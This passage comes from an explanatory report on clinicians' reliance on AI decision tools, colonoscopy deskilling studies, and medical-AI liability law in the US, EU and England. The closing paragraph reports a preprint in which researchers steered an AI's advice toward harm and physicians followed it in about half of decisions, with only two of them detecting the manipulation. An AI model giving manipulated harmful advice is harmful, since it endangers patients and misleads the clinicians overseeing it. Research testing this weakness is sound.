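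The ranked list is the clearer warning, because radiologists who saw it usually settled on its first diagnosis even when that diagnosis was wrong. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses looks complete, so doctors stop thinking of others.

Other recent work also finds that explanations add little. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. AI predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Also highlighting the areas behind each prediction raised it to 88.5%, which was not a significant further gain. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) concludes that almost every type of explanation changes how much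 weight clinicians give to advice, but doesn't necessarily help them tell right advice from wrong.

Explanations can make people more confident without making them more accurate. In an experiment reported in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), adding explanations to the AI's answer raised participants' confidence, but their accuracy stayed at about 49%.

A better explanation gives the clinician a fact to check. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of question answering, explanations that cited specific evidence in the question increased appropriate switching by 12%. A sepsis alert could name the abnormal blood result and the time of the test, so that a nurse can see whether the result is out of date. She should check these facts rather than rely on how convincing the explanation sounds, because it may not describe how the model reached its answer.

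### Displayed uncertainty

A tool can also show how likely its output is to be right. This helps only if the figures are calibrated, meaning they match how often the tool is right. Of 100 X-rays that a tool rates as 70% likely to show pneumonia, about 70 should show it. If only 40 do at one hospital, the figures will mislead clinicians there, even if they were accurate where the vendor tested the tool.

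*AI, Take the Wheel* cites a 2020 medical study in which assistance that included confidence scores led to more accurate diagnoses than assistance that didn't. It also cites evidence that people make better decisions when they see a range as well as a single estimate. But clinicians may not use this information well. The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment saw probabilities, and still did worse with the AI than without it when its predictions were uncertain.

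That result suggests withholding a prediction when its uncertainty is very high. The screen must then show that the tool has no result, because a radiologist could easily read a blank as "normal".

### An independent judgement

Requiring clinicians to record their own answer before seeing the tool's is a form of cognitive forcing, which means making people think before they accept advice. The clinician might enter a provisional diagnosis and the finding that best supports it, then compare both with the tool's output.

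The main risk of this order is under-reliance. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026) cites controlled studies of second-opinion systems in which people erred more often by ignoring good advice than by following bad advice. It also notes that cognitive forcing makes systems harder to use. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, each extra point of confidence in a first answer was associated with 42% lower odds of switching to a conflicting AI answer. The finding was exploratory, but a form that makes a doctor justify her diagnosis could plausibly make her more confident in it.

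Extra steps can also stop clinicians from using a voluntary tool at all, which prevents over-reliance but deprives them of the tool's correct answers.

### The June 2026 nudge trial

A more selective approach is to point out which advice looks doubtful. Qazi's team tested this in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a preprint posted on June 2, 2026. Their earlier trial had shown how planted errors affect AI-trained physicians. The 72 participants in the new study had each completed at least 10 hours of training on language models. They worked through six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which contained deliberate, clinically significant errors.

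The researchers randomly assigned the physicians to see the recommendations alone or with a behavioural nudge, a change in presentation that leaves people free to choose. The nudge showed physicians ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmark tests, to set expectations. It also gave each recommendation a numerical accuracy rating and a traffic-light colour, based on the average rating from three language models of different families.

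Blinded reviewers used an expert rubric to score diagnostic reasoning, the main outcome. Physicians with the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

This is encouraging, since the physicians were already trained and the nudge required nothing of them. But the score averages all six cases. If the nudge helped only on the three with errors, the gain on those was about 15 points. It could also have made physicians more willing to accept the three correct recommendations, and the average doesn't separate these effects. The trial also can't separate the effects of the nudge's two parts, a general accuracy figure and a rating for each case. The rating probably mattered more, because a general figure can't show which recommendations are wrong.

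The planted errors may also have been unusually easy for the other models to detect. Researchers inserted them into ChatGPT's advice, so the three rating models were not especially likely to make the same mistakes. In practice, models trained on similar material may share an error, and the light would then be green even though the advice was wrong. A hospital should therefore test such ratings on real mistakes its own tool has made.

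### Reserving extra checks for doubtful or dangerous cases

In the earlier example of 1,000 cases, making clinicians more suspicious of the tool every time prevented 12 errors and caused 28.

Now suppose a prompt appears in half of the cases where the tool is wrong and a tenth of those where it is right, and has the same effect on clinicians whenever it appears. It would appear in 148 of the 1,000 cases, preventing six errors and causing about three. At two minutes each, the extra checks would take about five hours instead of 33. With these numbers, a prompt improves accuracy only if it is more than 2.3 times as likely to appear on wrong advice as on right advice.

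The consequences of an error also matter. Suppose a two-minute check catches half of all errors. If an error leads to ten hours of avoidable work, the check saves staff time once the chance of an error exceeds about 0.7%. If an error leads to only ten minutes of work, the chance would have to exceed 40%. When errors can also harm the patient, the check is worth doing at lower error rates.

A hospital could require an extra step when:

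- the clinician's recorded answer differs from the tool's
- the tool is uncertain, or a second model disagrees with it
- the patient or image is unlike those on which the hospital tested the tool
- the next action is hard to reverse, such as surgery, discharge or stopping a blood thinner.

Workflows need other triggers for a second look besides disagreement between the clinician and the tool, because both can make the same mistake. AHRQ warns of confirmation bias, which leads clinicians to examine an output less closely when it matches what they already suspect.

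The checking step should fit the risk. If a drug dose looks doubtful, the software could prompt the doctor to re-enter the patient's weight and kidney function. A checkbox labelled "I have reviewed this" takes time without directing the doctor to anything specific.

### Training

Neither the nudge trial nor the first trial by Qazi's team had an untrained group, so neither could measure how much training helps. General warnings have a limit, because a doctor who knows that models can be biased still has to recognise a biased answer.

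Practice on cases is probably more useful. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot in which second-year medical students heard a lecture on AI's abilities and limitations, then used a web application with a built-in chatbot. A hospital could do the same with its own tool, using old cases with known outcomes. The cases should include correct output that clinicians tend to reject as well as errors they tend to accept, because a set of mostly errors would teach them to distrust the tool. The hospital can measure *o* and *u* before and after the course, and again some months later.

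Knowledge of medicine may protect clinicians from wrong AI advice more than knowledge of AI does. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* describes an experiment on skin diagnosis in which explanations increased automation bias among lay people, while experienced physicians better resisted wrong advice. The two groups differ in many ways, so this is weak evidence about training, but it is another reason for hospitals to worry if clinicians lose skills by relying on a tool.

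### Protected time

The case for protected time is indirect. An editorial published with the Jabbour study warned that clinicians' usual time pressures would probably worsen errors from automation bias.

Suppose a radiologist reads 60 X-rays in a session and the software marks nine for a second look. At three minutes each, she needs 27 minutes for these checks. If managers have already used the time the tool saves to add more patients, she will have to skip some checks or finish late. A hospital should therefore estimate the checking time during a pilot, schedule it before deciding how many extra patients the tool allows, and keep it free from calls and messages.

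### The Polish colonoscopy study

Deskilling is a decline in a clinician's ability to do a task unaided after relying on automation. Much of the debate about it concerns colonoscopy, in which AI can mark possible polyps on the live video. Doctors look especially for adenomas, which are growths that can become cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which doctors find at least one adenoma, and a higher rate is associated with fewer later cancers and deaths.

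*Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reviews a study by Budzyń and colleagues at four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool for colonoscopy in late 2021. After that, the date of an examination determined whether the doctor used AI. The researchers compared 795 examinations done without AI in the three months before the tool arrived with 648 done without it in the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

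The detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The decline remained after adjustment for patients' age, sex and other factors. The average number of advanced adenomas, which are more likely to become cancer, did not change.

The study was observational, so something other than AI may have caused the fall. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London notes that the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so busier doctors may have had less time to look. The centres may also have changed in other ways. Osmani doubts that doctors with decades of experience could lose a skill within three months, and they may instead have changed their habits. Zhou adds that the study didn't report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel,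 which can strongly affect detection.

Patients also differed between the periods, but not every difference helps explain the result. The share of women fell from 62% to 55%, which should have raised the detection rate because men are more likely to have adenomas.

One possible mechanism is that doctors wait for the software's marks instead of searching the whole image. In a separate study, doctors' eyes moved less across the screen when they used AI. Budzyń and colleagues called their own work hypothesis-generating in a reply to *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues, 2025) and two other letters.

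If the effect is real, it could also make AI look better than it is. Zhou cites a meta-analysis of 44 randomized trials that found detection rates of 44.7% with AI and 36.7% without. Some of that gap could exist because doctors who had got used to the tool performed worse without it. Zhou cautions that nobody can tell without knowing whether the doctors in each trial's comparison group had previously used AI.

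### A later test in Norway

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors before they had AI, while they had it and after it was removed. The study covered 5,013 colonoscopies at three clinics between November 2021 and June 2025. Mori also worked on the Polish study.

| Examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
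|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the less experienced doctors showed a statistically significant improvement with AI. After the tool was removed, neither group's performance differed significantly from its starting level. Six doctors did worse than at the start, five did better and two did the same.

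Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI in their other examinations, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. The two results could both be right if AI changes how doctors search but the effect fades once they stop using it. The effect would still matter if a hospital's tool failed for an afternoon.

The Norwegian study had no comparison group, and the less experienced doctors might have improved with practice, which could hide some loss of skill. Three of them performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval allows for a fall from 28% to about 23%, so the study doesn't rule out a meaningful loss. Pedersen and colleagues also cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which unaided detection did not decline after AI was introduced, although changes over time could have affected that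 result too.

### Keeping clinicians able to work without the tool

Van de Sande and colleagues argue that a change in skills isn't necessarily harmful. If AI reliably takes over part of a task, clinicians can pay more attention to the rest. The change becomes dangerous when the tool is unavailable or wrong and nobody can do the work it took over. A hospital should therefore decide which skills it needs to preserve, starting with those clinicians need to keep working when the tool fails and to recognise its mistakes.

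Van de Sande and colleagues recommend scheduling practice with the AI off, in routine work or simulation, and auditing performance separately with and without it. Another letter in the same exchange recommends AI-off sessions and structured competency tests for trainees. This advice is sensible, but nobody yet knows how much practice is enough.

Doctors may miss more polyps when the tool is off. Based on the Norwegian figures, if less experienced doctors worked without AI in 100 of every 1,000 colonoscopies, they would find polyps in about eight fewer patients. A supervisor could watch these examinations, or trainees could practise on recorded videos. The experienced doctors gained nothing measurable from the tool, so turning it off for them should make little difference to patients.

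Audits need many cases. With 100 unaided colonoscopies, a doctor's detection rate of 28% has a margin of error of about nine percentage points. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a fall as large as the Polish one, an audit would need roughly 820 examinations in each period. Most hospitals will have to combine doctors' results to detect a fall, and test doctors on recorded cases to find those who need help.

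Even skilled clinicians can't cover for a failed AI tool if there are too few of them. If a breast screening programme has replaced a reader with AI, as in the Swedish trial, its radiologists would have nearly twice as many readings to do when the tool failed. Mammograms can wait for a few days, but a ward that depends on sepsis alerts needs a replacement immediately. Its nurses should have a simple vital-signs score to use instead, and they should rehearse switching to it on every shift before an outage happens.

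## What the law asks of vendors, institutions and clinicians

Even a well-designed check will sometimes fail, and the patient may then want compensation. In an invented case, a 60-year-old man has a chest X-ray for a cough that won't go away. The hospital's AI tool marks nothing, and the radiologist, who sees the tool's output alongside the image, reports the X-ray as normal. Eight months later a scan shows lung cancer, and an expert reviewing the first X-ray finds a small tumour that both the tool and the radiologist missed. The man's chance of surviving five years has fallen from 45% to 20%.

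He could claim against the radiologist, the hospital or the vendor. In most such claims he has to prove negligence, meaning that someone failed to take reasonable care and this harmed him. Under strict liability, which applies to defective products, he has to prove that the product was defective and harmed him, but not that anyone was careless.

| Claim against | United States | European Union | England |
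|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist | Malpractice, under state law | Negligence or breach of contract, under national law | Negligence, though an NHS patient normally sues the trust |
| Institution | For its employees' negligence and its own | The same, under national law | The same, plus a duty to the patient that it can't hand over to a vendor |
| Vendor | Negligence and product liability, though courts differ on software | Strict liability for software placed on the market after 9 December 2026 | Negligence, with strict liability doubtful unless the software is part of a physical product |

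### The claims in the United States

Malpractice is negligence by a professional. The patient needs expert witnesses to testify that a reasonably careful radiologist would have reported the tumour. Either side can use the fact that the tool did not flag it. The radiologist's lawyer can argue that this shows how faint the tumour was, and the patient's lawyer can argue that the radiologist relied on the tool instead of looking. Agreeing with the software is not in itself a defence, because the legal standard is what a reasonably careful radiologist would have done.

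The patient also has to show that the miss made a difference. His chance of survival was below 50% even before the miss, so in some states he can't recover damages for the lost chance, because he would probably have died anyway. Other states award damages in proportion to the chance lost. In Massachusetts, if full damages were $1 million, he would receive $250,000, because the miss lowered his chance of survival by 25 percentage points.

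If the hospital employs the radiologist, it has to pay for her negligence. Many American radiologists belong to independent groups, but a hospital can still be liable if the patient reasonably believed the radiologist worked for it. In many states the patient can also sue the hospital for its own negligence, for example if it never tested the tool on its own scanners or ignored reports that the tool was missing tumours.

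A claim against the vendor would say that the tool's design was defective or its warnings inadequate. It faces several obstacles:

- American courts have traditionally treated products as physical things. Some have recently let product claims about software go ahead, but the law isn't settled.
- A maker of medical devices can usually meet its duty to warn by warning the doctor, who is supposed to pass on what the patient needs to know.
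- The Supreme Court held in 2008 that the strictest form of approval by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the federal regulator of medical devices, blocks most product claims under state law. Most imaging AI reaches the market through clearance based on similarity to an existing device, which usually leaves such claims open.
- The vendor can argue that the radiologist would have missed the tumour whatever the tool did.

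The last argument depends on the two reliance rates defined earlier. A patient who argues that the tool should have marked his tumour must show that a mark would probably have changed the report. He may be unable to show this if the hospital's radiologists ignore more than half of the correct marks on tumours they would otherwise miss.

If he argues that the hospital should never have used the tool, he must show that the radiologist would probably have seen the tumour without it. Taken at face value, Chen's mammography study implies that readers working alone would have caught at least 52% of the unmarked cancers they missed with the tool. But a study of ten readers can't establish what this radiologist would have done, so a court would want evidence about her.

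The workflow determines whether there is evidence of the tool's influence on a clinician's answer. If she recorded "normal" before seeing the output, the absence of a flag could hardly have caused her first answer. If she saw the case and the output together, nobody can tell afterwards whether the output influenced her.

### Federal rules on decision software and discrimination

A US statute exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device if it meets four conditions. The software must:

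1. not analyse a medical image, or a signal such as a heart tracing
2. display or analyse medical information about a patient, or general information such as guidelines
3. support a health professional's decision without replacing it
4. let the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that she doesn't have to rely mainly on the software.

The chest X-ray tool fails the first condition, so it is a device. Software that suggests a drug from the patient's chart and shows the basis for the suggestion may be exempt. A sepsis alert is more likely to be a device, partly because a nurse with only minutes to act may not have time to review the basis for the alert.

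The FDA revised its guidance on these conditions in January 2026. The 2022 version treated software as a device if it gave one specific recommendation rather than a list of options. Under the revision, the agency doesn't intend to enforce device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. More decision software can therefore reach hospitals without FDA review, which leaves more of the testing to buyers. Such guidance describes how the agency interprets the statute and doesn't bind courts.

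FDA clearance permits a vendor to sell a tool for a stated use. It doesn't decide a malpractice claim, because a radiologist can still use a cleared tool carelessly.

A separate federal rule, issued in 2024 under section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, addresses discrimination by hospitals and clinics that receive federal health funds. It covers "patient care decision support tools", a category that includes simple scoring charts as well as AI. Since May 2025, these institutions have had to make reasonable efforts to identify which of their tools use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each of those tools.

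An X-ray tool that uses only the image may have none of these inputs, though the rule's general ban on discrimination still applies to its use. If the tool also uses the patient's age, the hospital has to look into that use. Using age isn't forbidden, since it can be medically relevant. The rule would help our patient only if the tool's failure was related to one of these characteristics. To recover damages for an ordinary missed finding, he would still need a malpractice or product liability claim.

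### What mock jurors think of radiologists who disagree with AI

Few AI malpractice cases have reached a verdict, so researchers have asked members of the public to judge invented ones. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025) gave more than 1,300 US adults a short account of a patient suing a radiologist for missing either a brain bleed or a cancer. The accounts differed in what the AI had done. The table shows the share of participants who sided with the patient.

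| What the account said about AI | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI missed it too, and seldom misses | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| The AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| The AI found it, but often raises false alarms | 48.8% | 73.1% |

Agreeing with the AI gave the radiologist little protection, and the differences between the first two rows could easily be chance. Disagreeing with it hurt her much more. When the AI caught the abnormality she missed, the share against her was 23 percentage points higher for the bleed and 15 higher for the cancer than when the AI also missed it. Telling participants how often the AI's marks were false removed that increase for the bleed but made much less difference for the cancer.

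The order in which radiologists read the scan and see the AI's output may also matter. In a later experiment by Bernstein's team, participants judged a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. About three-quarters sided against her if she had read the scan once, with the AI's output, but only about half did if she had read it first without the AI and then again with it.

In an earlier experiment, *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021), 2,000 US adults judged a doctor's choice of drug dose. When the AI recommended standard care, they judged doctors who accepted the advice less harshly than those who rejected it. When the AI recommended unusual care, rejecting the advice did not similarly reduce the harshness of their judgments.

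These percentages don't predict verdicts. Participants read a few paragraphs alone and online, while real jurors hear expert witnesses on both sides, receive a judge's instructions and have to agree with each other. Most claims also end before trial because the parties settle or the patient drops the claim. Even when the radiologist used no AI, more than half of the participants sided against the radiologist, whereas doctors win most malpractice trials. Because the researchers randomly assigned the accounts, the direction of the differences is better evidence than their size.

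Hospitals may respond badly to these findings. A radiologist who fears a record of her disagreeing with the tool may accept marks she believes are false, and patients will then have unnecessary scans. Hospitals could instead record how often the tool is wrong, which may help a court understand why a radiologist dismissed a mark.

### Article 26 of the EU's AI Act

In the EU, the patient's claims against the radiologist and the hospital depend on national law. In Germany, for instance, if a doctor makes a gross error of a kind that could have caused the injury, the court presumes that it did unless the doctor proves otherwise.

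The AI Act adds duties that regulators enforce. It classes an AI tool as high-risk if the tool is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and needs an independent assessment before sale. Software that helps to diagnose cancer normally does. Article 26 sets out what the deployer, here the hospital, must do with a high-risk tool:

- use it according to the vendor's instructions
- assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support
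- make sure the data it feeds in are relevant and representative, as far as it controls them
- monitor the tool, and suspend its use and tell the vendor and the authorities if it appears to present a risk
- report serious incidents
- keep the logs under its control for at least six months.

The second duty partly addresses the objection that a "human in the loop" may lack the time or authority to question the output. However, the article doesn't specify how much time a radiologist needs for each X-ray, so a hospital could appoint a competent overseer who has no time to check the output. The six-month minimum for keeping logs would also be too short for our patient, whose cancer was found after eight months, though other laws may require longer storage.

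These duties don't apply yet because the EU's amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them when it entered into force on 27 July 2026 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk systems that the Act lists by use, such as those for triaging emergency patients, and from 2 August 2028 to those covered because they are part of regulated products, including medical devices. Until then, device law and national negligence law still apply, so a hospital must still use the tool carefully.

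Even after 2028, a breach of Article 26 won't by itself create a right to damages, though the patient's lawyer could cite it as evidence of negligence.

### The new EU Product Liability Directive

Patients' claims against vendors will change sooner. Directive 2024/2853 replaces the 1985 product liability rules, and member states must adopt it in national law by 9 December 2026. According to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026), the directive treats software as a product however the vendor supplies it, including as a cloud service, and treats the provider of an AI system as its manufacturer.

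The Directive covers only products placed on the market or put into service after that date. If the hospital in our case installed its tool in 2025, the old rules apply. A patient with the same injury from a tool first sold in 2027 would have a stronger claim. A substantial update by the vendor might count as a new product, though lawyers will probably dispute this.

A missed tumour doesn't prove that the tool was defective. If the tool has a sensitivity of 90% and the vendor stated this clearly, a buyer should expect it to miss ten tumours in every hundred. The patient has a better case if sensitivity was 70% on this hospital's machines, or if an update had made it worse. The patient probably can't find this out alone, so a court can order the vendor to disclose evidence once the patient has made a plausible case. If the vendor refuses, the court presumes a defect. It can also presume a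 defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the patient's claim is at least probable.

Vendors remain responsible for defects caused by their updates or by their failure to supply updates needed for safety. Medical Protection's *Closing the AI liability gap* (2026) adds that vendors can't use a contract to limit their liability to an injured person. Anyone who substantially modifies a product after sale can also be liable, which could include a hospital that retrains a vendor's model without the vendor's involvement.

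### Negligence claims in England

A patient in England would normally sue the NHS trust that runs the hospital. The trust has to pay for the negligence of the radiologists it employs, so the radiologist is unlikely to pay damages herself. Under the basic test, from the 1957 case *Bolam*, she was not negligent if a responsible body of radiologists would have done the same. A later case, *Bolitho*, adds that their opinion must withstand logical analysis.

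No English court has yet settled how these tests apply to clinical AI. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT), a government-backed body of legal experts, published a statement in July 2026 to reduce the uncertainty. In *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, the statement's drafters, Lavy, Munden and colleagues, describe it as authoritative, but no court has to follow it.

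According to *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026), an analysis for clinical cases by the law firm Clyde & Co, a professional who doesn't understand a tool well enough will find it hard to show that she used it with reasonable care. The Taskforce also thinks she could be negligent for not using one. For example, a patient might reasonably object if a radiologist had a tool that was effective at finding tumours and left it off for no logical reason. A better average score shouldn't be enough to prove negligence, since the tool may perform worse on her hospital's patients.

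The trust also has a non-delegable duty, which means it can pay another company to do part of the work but remains responsible to the patient for whether that work is done carefully. Mandagere (2026), in *You could be liable for not using AI*, reports the UKJT's example of a trust that buys a diagnostic tool and can't escape liability by arguing that a defect was the developer's fault. The duty probably doesn't make the trust liable for every wrong output, because the law normally still requires that somebody was careless.

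The UKJT suggests that a developer would owe the patient its own duty of care if it knew, or should have known, that its output was likely to contain harmful errors that are hard for radiologists to detect. A patient could cite the experiments on missed cancers here, because a vendor that knows readers often overlook what its tool leaves unmarked will struggle to argue that it expected the radiologist to catch every miss. The UKJT also thinks that supplying software updates could show that a developer has taken on a duty of care, according to Mondaq's *AI Liability*.

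Causation would be harder for our patient to prove in England than in Massachusetts. In 2005 the House of Lords, then the highest court, rejected a claim by a man whose chance of surviving ten years had fallen from 42% to 25% after a doctor missed his cancer. Our patient's chance was 45% before the miss, so he too would probably get nothing for the lost chance itself. He could still claim for extra pain or treatment that the delay caused. If his chance had been 60%, he could have claimed for the whole loss.

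Missing records can count against the party that should have kept them. The UKJT says a court may view the patient's evidence generously if a developer should have recorded certain inputs but didn't, or if a professional should have written down why she trusted an output. Experts might reconstruct what happened by running the same version of the tool on the old X-ray, if the hospital knows which version it was using.

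### Is software a product in England?

Strict liability in Great Britain comes from the Consumer Protection Act 1987, whose definition of a product was written with physical goods in mind. Lawyers differ in how sure they are of the Act's effect on AI. Medical Protection states that the Act doesn't apply to software. Phillips (2026), in *Doctors, Bots And The Buck*, writes that courts have held that software isn't a product under the Act, but that the position "isn't entirely settled". The UKJT's test is whether the software is part of a physical object. Clyde & Co suggest that, under this test, a chatbot probably isn't a product, but radiology equipment containing AI might be.

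For our patient, the answer could depend on how the hospital bought the tool. He might have a strict liability claim against the X-ray machine's manufacturer if the machine came with the model built in, but probably not if the hospital subscribed to the same model over the internet. The patient has no control over that choice, and it doesn't change how dangerous a missed tumour is.

The Law Commission, the official body that recommends changes to the law, proposes in its *Product liability* project to remove this distinction by counting all software and AI systems as products. The consultation runs from 8 October 2026 to 14 January 2027, and the Commission expects to publish a final report in late 2027. The government would then have to decide whether to legislate.

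Mondaq's *Will Great Britain Follow The EU With Reform Of Product Liability Law?* describes a proposal for cases in which a defect is exceptionally hard to prove. The vendor could either accept the alleged defect and pay damages starting at 50% of the full amount, or take on the burden of proving that there was no defect. A vendor confident in its evidence would presumably try to prove this, while one with poor records might prefer to pay.

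Unlike the rest of the UK, Northern Ireland is still subject to EU product liability law. Medical Protection expects the new Directive to take effect there on 9 December 2026, which could give patients in Northern Ireland a claim that patients elsewhere in the UK lack.

### NHS Resolution's guidance

NHS Resolution handles negligence claims against the NHS in England. In September 2026 it confirmed, in *guidance on scheme coverage and liability issues* for AI, that its schemes cover care involving these tools. They apply even if an employee used AI in a way the trust hadn't approved, as long as the employee was treating NHS patients as part of their job. The schemes don't cover the cost of defending criminal charges of gross negligence.

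Under the guidance, clinicians should always check an AI result before using it to make a clinical decision. In a claim, the main questions would include whether the clinician applied her own judgement, whether she followed the training and the tool's approved use, and whether anyone disregarded a known limitation. Trusts should be able to establish which version of a tool was in use at a given time, and should record reasons for following or overriding its recommendations. Recording a reason for every agreement would take a lot of writing in a service that reads hundreds of X-rays a day, so a trust will have to decide which cases need one.

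NHS Resolution thinks patients are far more likely to sue the NHS body than the developer. It therefore advises trusts to make sure their contracts let them recover money from the vendor.

Some tools fall outside device regulation. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* reports that, according to the UK's medicines and devices regulator, software isn't a medical device if it is intended only to transcribe or summarise consultations, draft letters or suggest codes for a clinician to review. Users of such software are still subject to negligence law. Pulse, a magazine for general practitioners (GPs), notes NHS England's warning that practices "may still be liable" for claims arising from AI transcription.

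### The "liability sink" argument

Medical Protection, a member-owned organisation that helps doctors facing claims, argued in its June 2026 paper that clinicians risk becoming "liability sinks" that absorb the blame for faults in software they don't control. Lawton, Morgan and Porter had used the phrase in *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence* (2024), work that Medical Protection's parent society helped to fund.

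A patient may accuse a doctor of negligence for rejecting an AI tool's advice that turns out to be right, or sue her for following advice that turns out to be wrong. In the second case, the patient may sue the doctor because she made the final decision and is easier to sue than the vendor, even though she didn't design the model and may not be able to tell why it gave that answer. Since software probably isn't a product under the 1987 Act, the vendor avoids strict liability, and the doctor could bear the whole loss.

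Medical Protection illustrates this with two hypothetical patients. One has a lung tumour that both an AI tool and a radiologist miss on an X-ray, much as in our case. The other bleeds severely after a GP follows AI advice to raise her dose of warfarin, a blood thinner. Medical Protection argues that the developer should share liability in both cases. It wants the government to apply strict liability to AI systems, and expects that doctors would then use them more readily and vendors would make them safer.

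Phillips, who works at a firm of patent attorneys, replies that negligence law can already divide fault. After examining what each party did, a court could blame both a hospital that failed to assess or monitor a tool and a manufacturer that made inaccurate claims about it. Suppose a court awarded our patient £400,000, holding the trust 60% responsible and the vendor 40%. The patient could collect the full amount from the trust, which could then recover £160,000 from the vendor under a 1978 statute on sharing liability.

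The reply is right about what the law allows, and Medical Protection's warning is too broad for doctors employed by the NHS. In our case the trust would pay the damages, not the radiologist. Personal liability is a more realistic danger for doctors in private practice, who arrange their own cover. Medical Protection supports many of these doctors, so it has an interest here. NHS doctors still have reason to worry about a complaint to their professional regulator, which can happen even if the trust pays the damages.

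But as Phillips acknowledges, a court's power to divide fault is of limited use if nobody can predict how the court will divide it. The trust can recover the £160,000 only if it proves that the vendor was also liable to the patient, which may require expensive evidence about how the model was built and tested. If the vendor is insolvent, the trust pays the whole amount.

Strict liability would make it easier to claim against the vendor, but a radiologist who carelessly misses an obvious tumour would still be negligent. Medical Protection offers no direct evidence that the reform would make clinical AI safer. It cites the safety records of drugs, aviation and medical devices, but those industries also have strong regulators, so liability may not explain their records.

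Neither side's answer helps a patient whom nobody treated carelessly. If the tumour was so faint that a good radiologist could have missed it, and the tool performed as its vendor had promised, the patient would probably lose against all three parties even under the new EU rules. New Zealand pays for many treatment injuries without proof of fault, but England has no general scheme of that kind. According to HTN, a UK government advisory body, the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, recommended in September 2026 that the Department of Health and Social Care bring together healthcare organisations across the UK to ensure that, as AI is adopted, patients have redress if their care falls below a reasonable standard. That wording would still leave out a patient whose care met the standard.

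## Writing down who is responsible for what

Before they switch a tool on, a hospital and its vendor can write down who must do each task and who is responsible if nobody does it. This can settle many of the questions that courts face when they divide blame after a patient is harmed.

A workable rule is to give each duty to the party that has the authority to act, the knowledge to see when action is needed, and the means, including time, to do it. For a sepsis alert, the vendor chooses the records used to train the model, so it should be responsible for describing them accurately. The hospital sets the alert threshold, so it should be responsible for how many false alerts its nurses get. The nurse can examine the patient when an alert arrives, and should be responsible for doing so if the hospital has given her the time.

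### Where authority, knowledge and means are split

Often no single party has all three. Suppose the vendor changes the model and most patients' scores shift. The vendor knows about the change, but only the hospital can test the new version on its own patients and move the threshold. They can divide the duty by requiring the vendor to give notice and the hospital to retest.

Suppose a night nurse notices that every patient on her ward has the same score. She knows something is wrong but can't switch the tool off, and the hospital may not want every nurse to be able to. In that case, the hospital has to give her a number to call and make sure that whoever answers can switch it off.

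Sometimes the party with the authority and the knowledge lacks the means. A rural clinic may know that it ought to test its tool but employ nobody who can do the statistics. Assigning the test to its only doctor would complete the paperwork, but the tool would still be untested. The clinic could pay the vendor or a larger hospital to run the test, and if neither will do it, the clinic shouldn't use the tool.

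A party could avoid duties under this rule by staying ignorant. A vendor that never asks hospitals about missed cases won't know of any. "Knowledge" therefore has to include what a party could find out with reasonable effort. Vendors and hospitals will disagree about what is reasonable, so it helps to name the checks in advance. For example, the vendor could agree to compare the tool's sensitivity across its ten largest customers every quarter.

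### Why "the clinician decides" is not enough

Hospital policies often cover responsibility in one sentence stating that the clinician makes the final decision. This helps patients by giving them one identifiable person to answer their questions. The Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB, 2024), whose member boards license and discipline US doctors, made human accountability one of six themes in its guidance on AI. That emphasis fits the boards' powers, since they can discipline a doctor but not a software company.

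Law360 reports that Jesse Ehrenfeld, then president of the American Medical Association (AMA), had "a little bit of an issue" with the boards' principles and thought responsibility should go to whoever is best placed to reduce the harm.

The clinician decides how to treat the patient, but she usually can't see that the model learned from billing codes, that an engineer recently changed it, or that nobody tested it on dialysis patients. She can't allow for such limits unless someone tells her about them. In *Who pays physicians to catch AI medical errors?*, Hudes describes an unreviewed preprint in which 225 physicians made harmful choices in 49.4% of decisions where researchers had steered the AI's advice toward harm, compared with 2.0% when the advice was sound. Only two physicians detected the manipulation.

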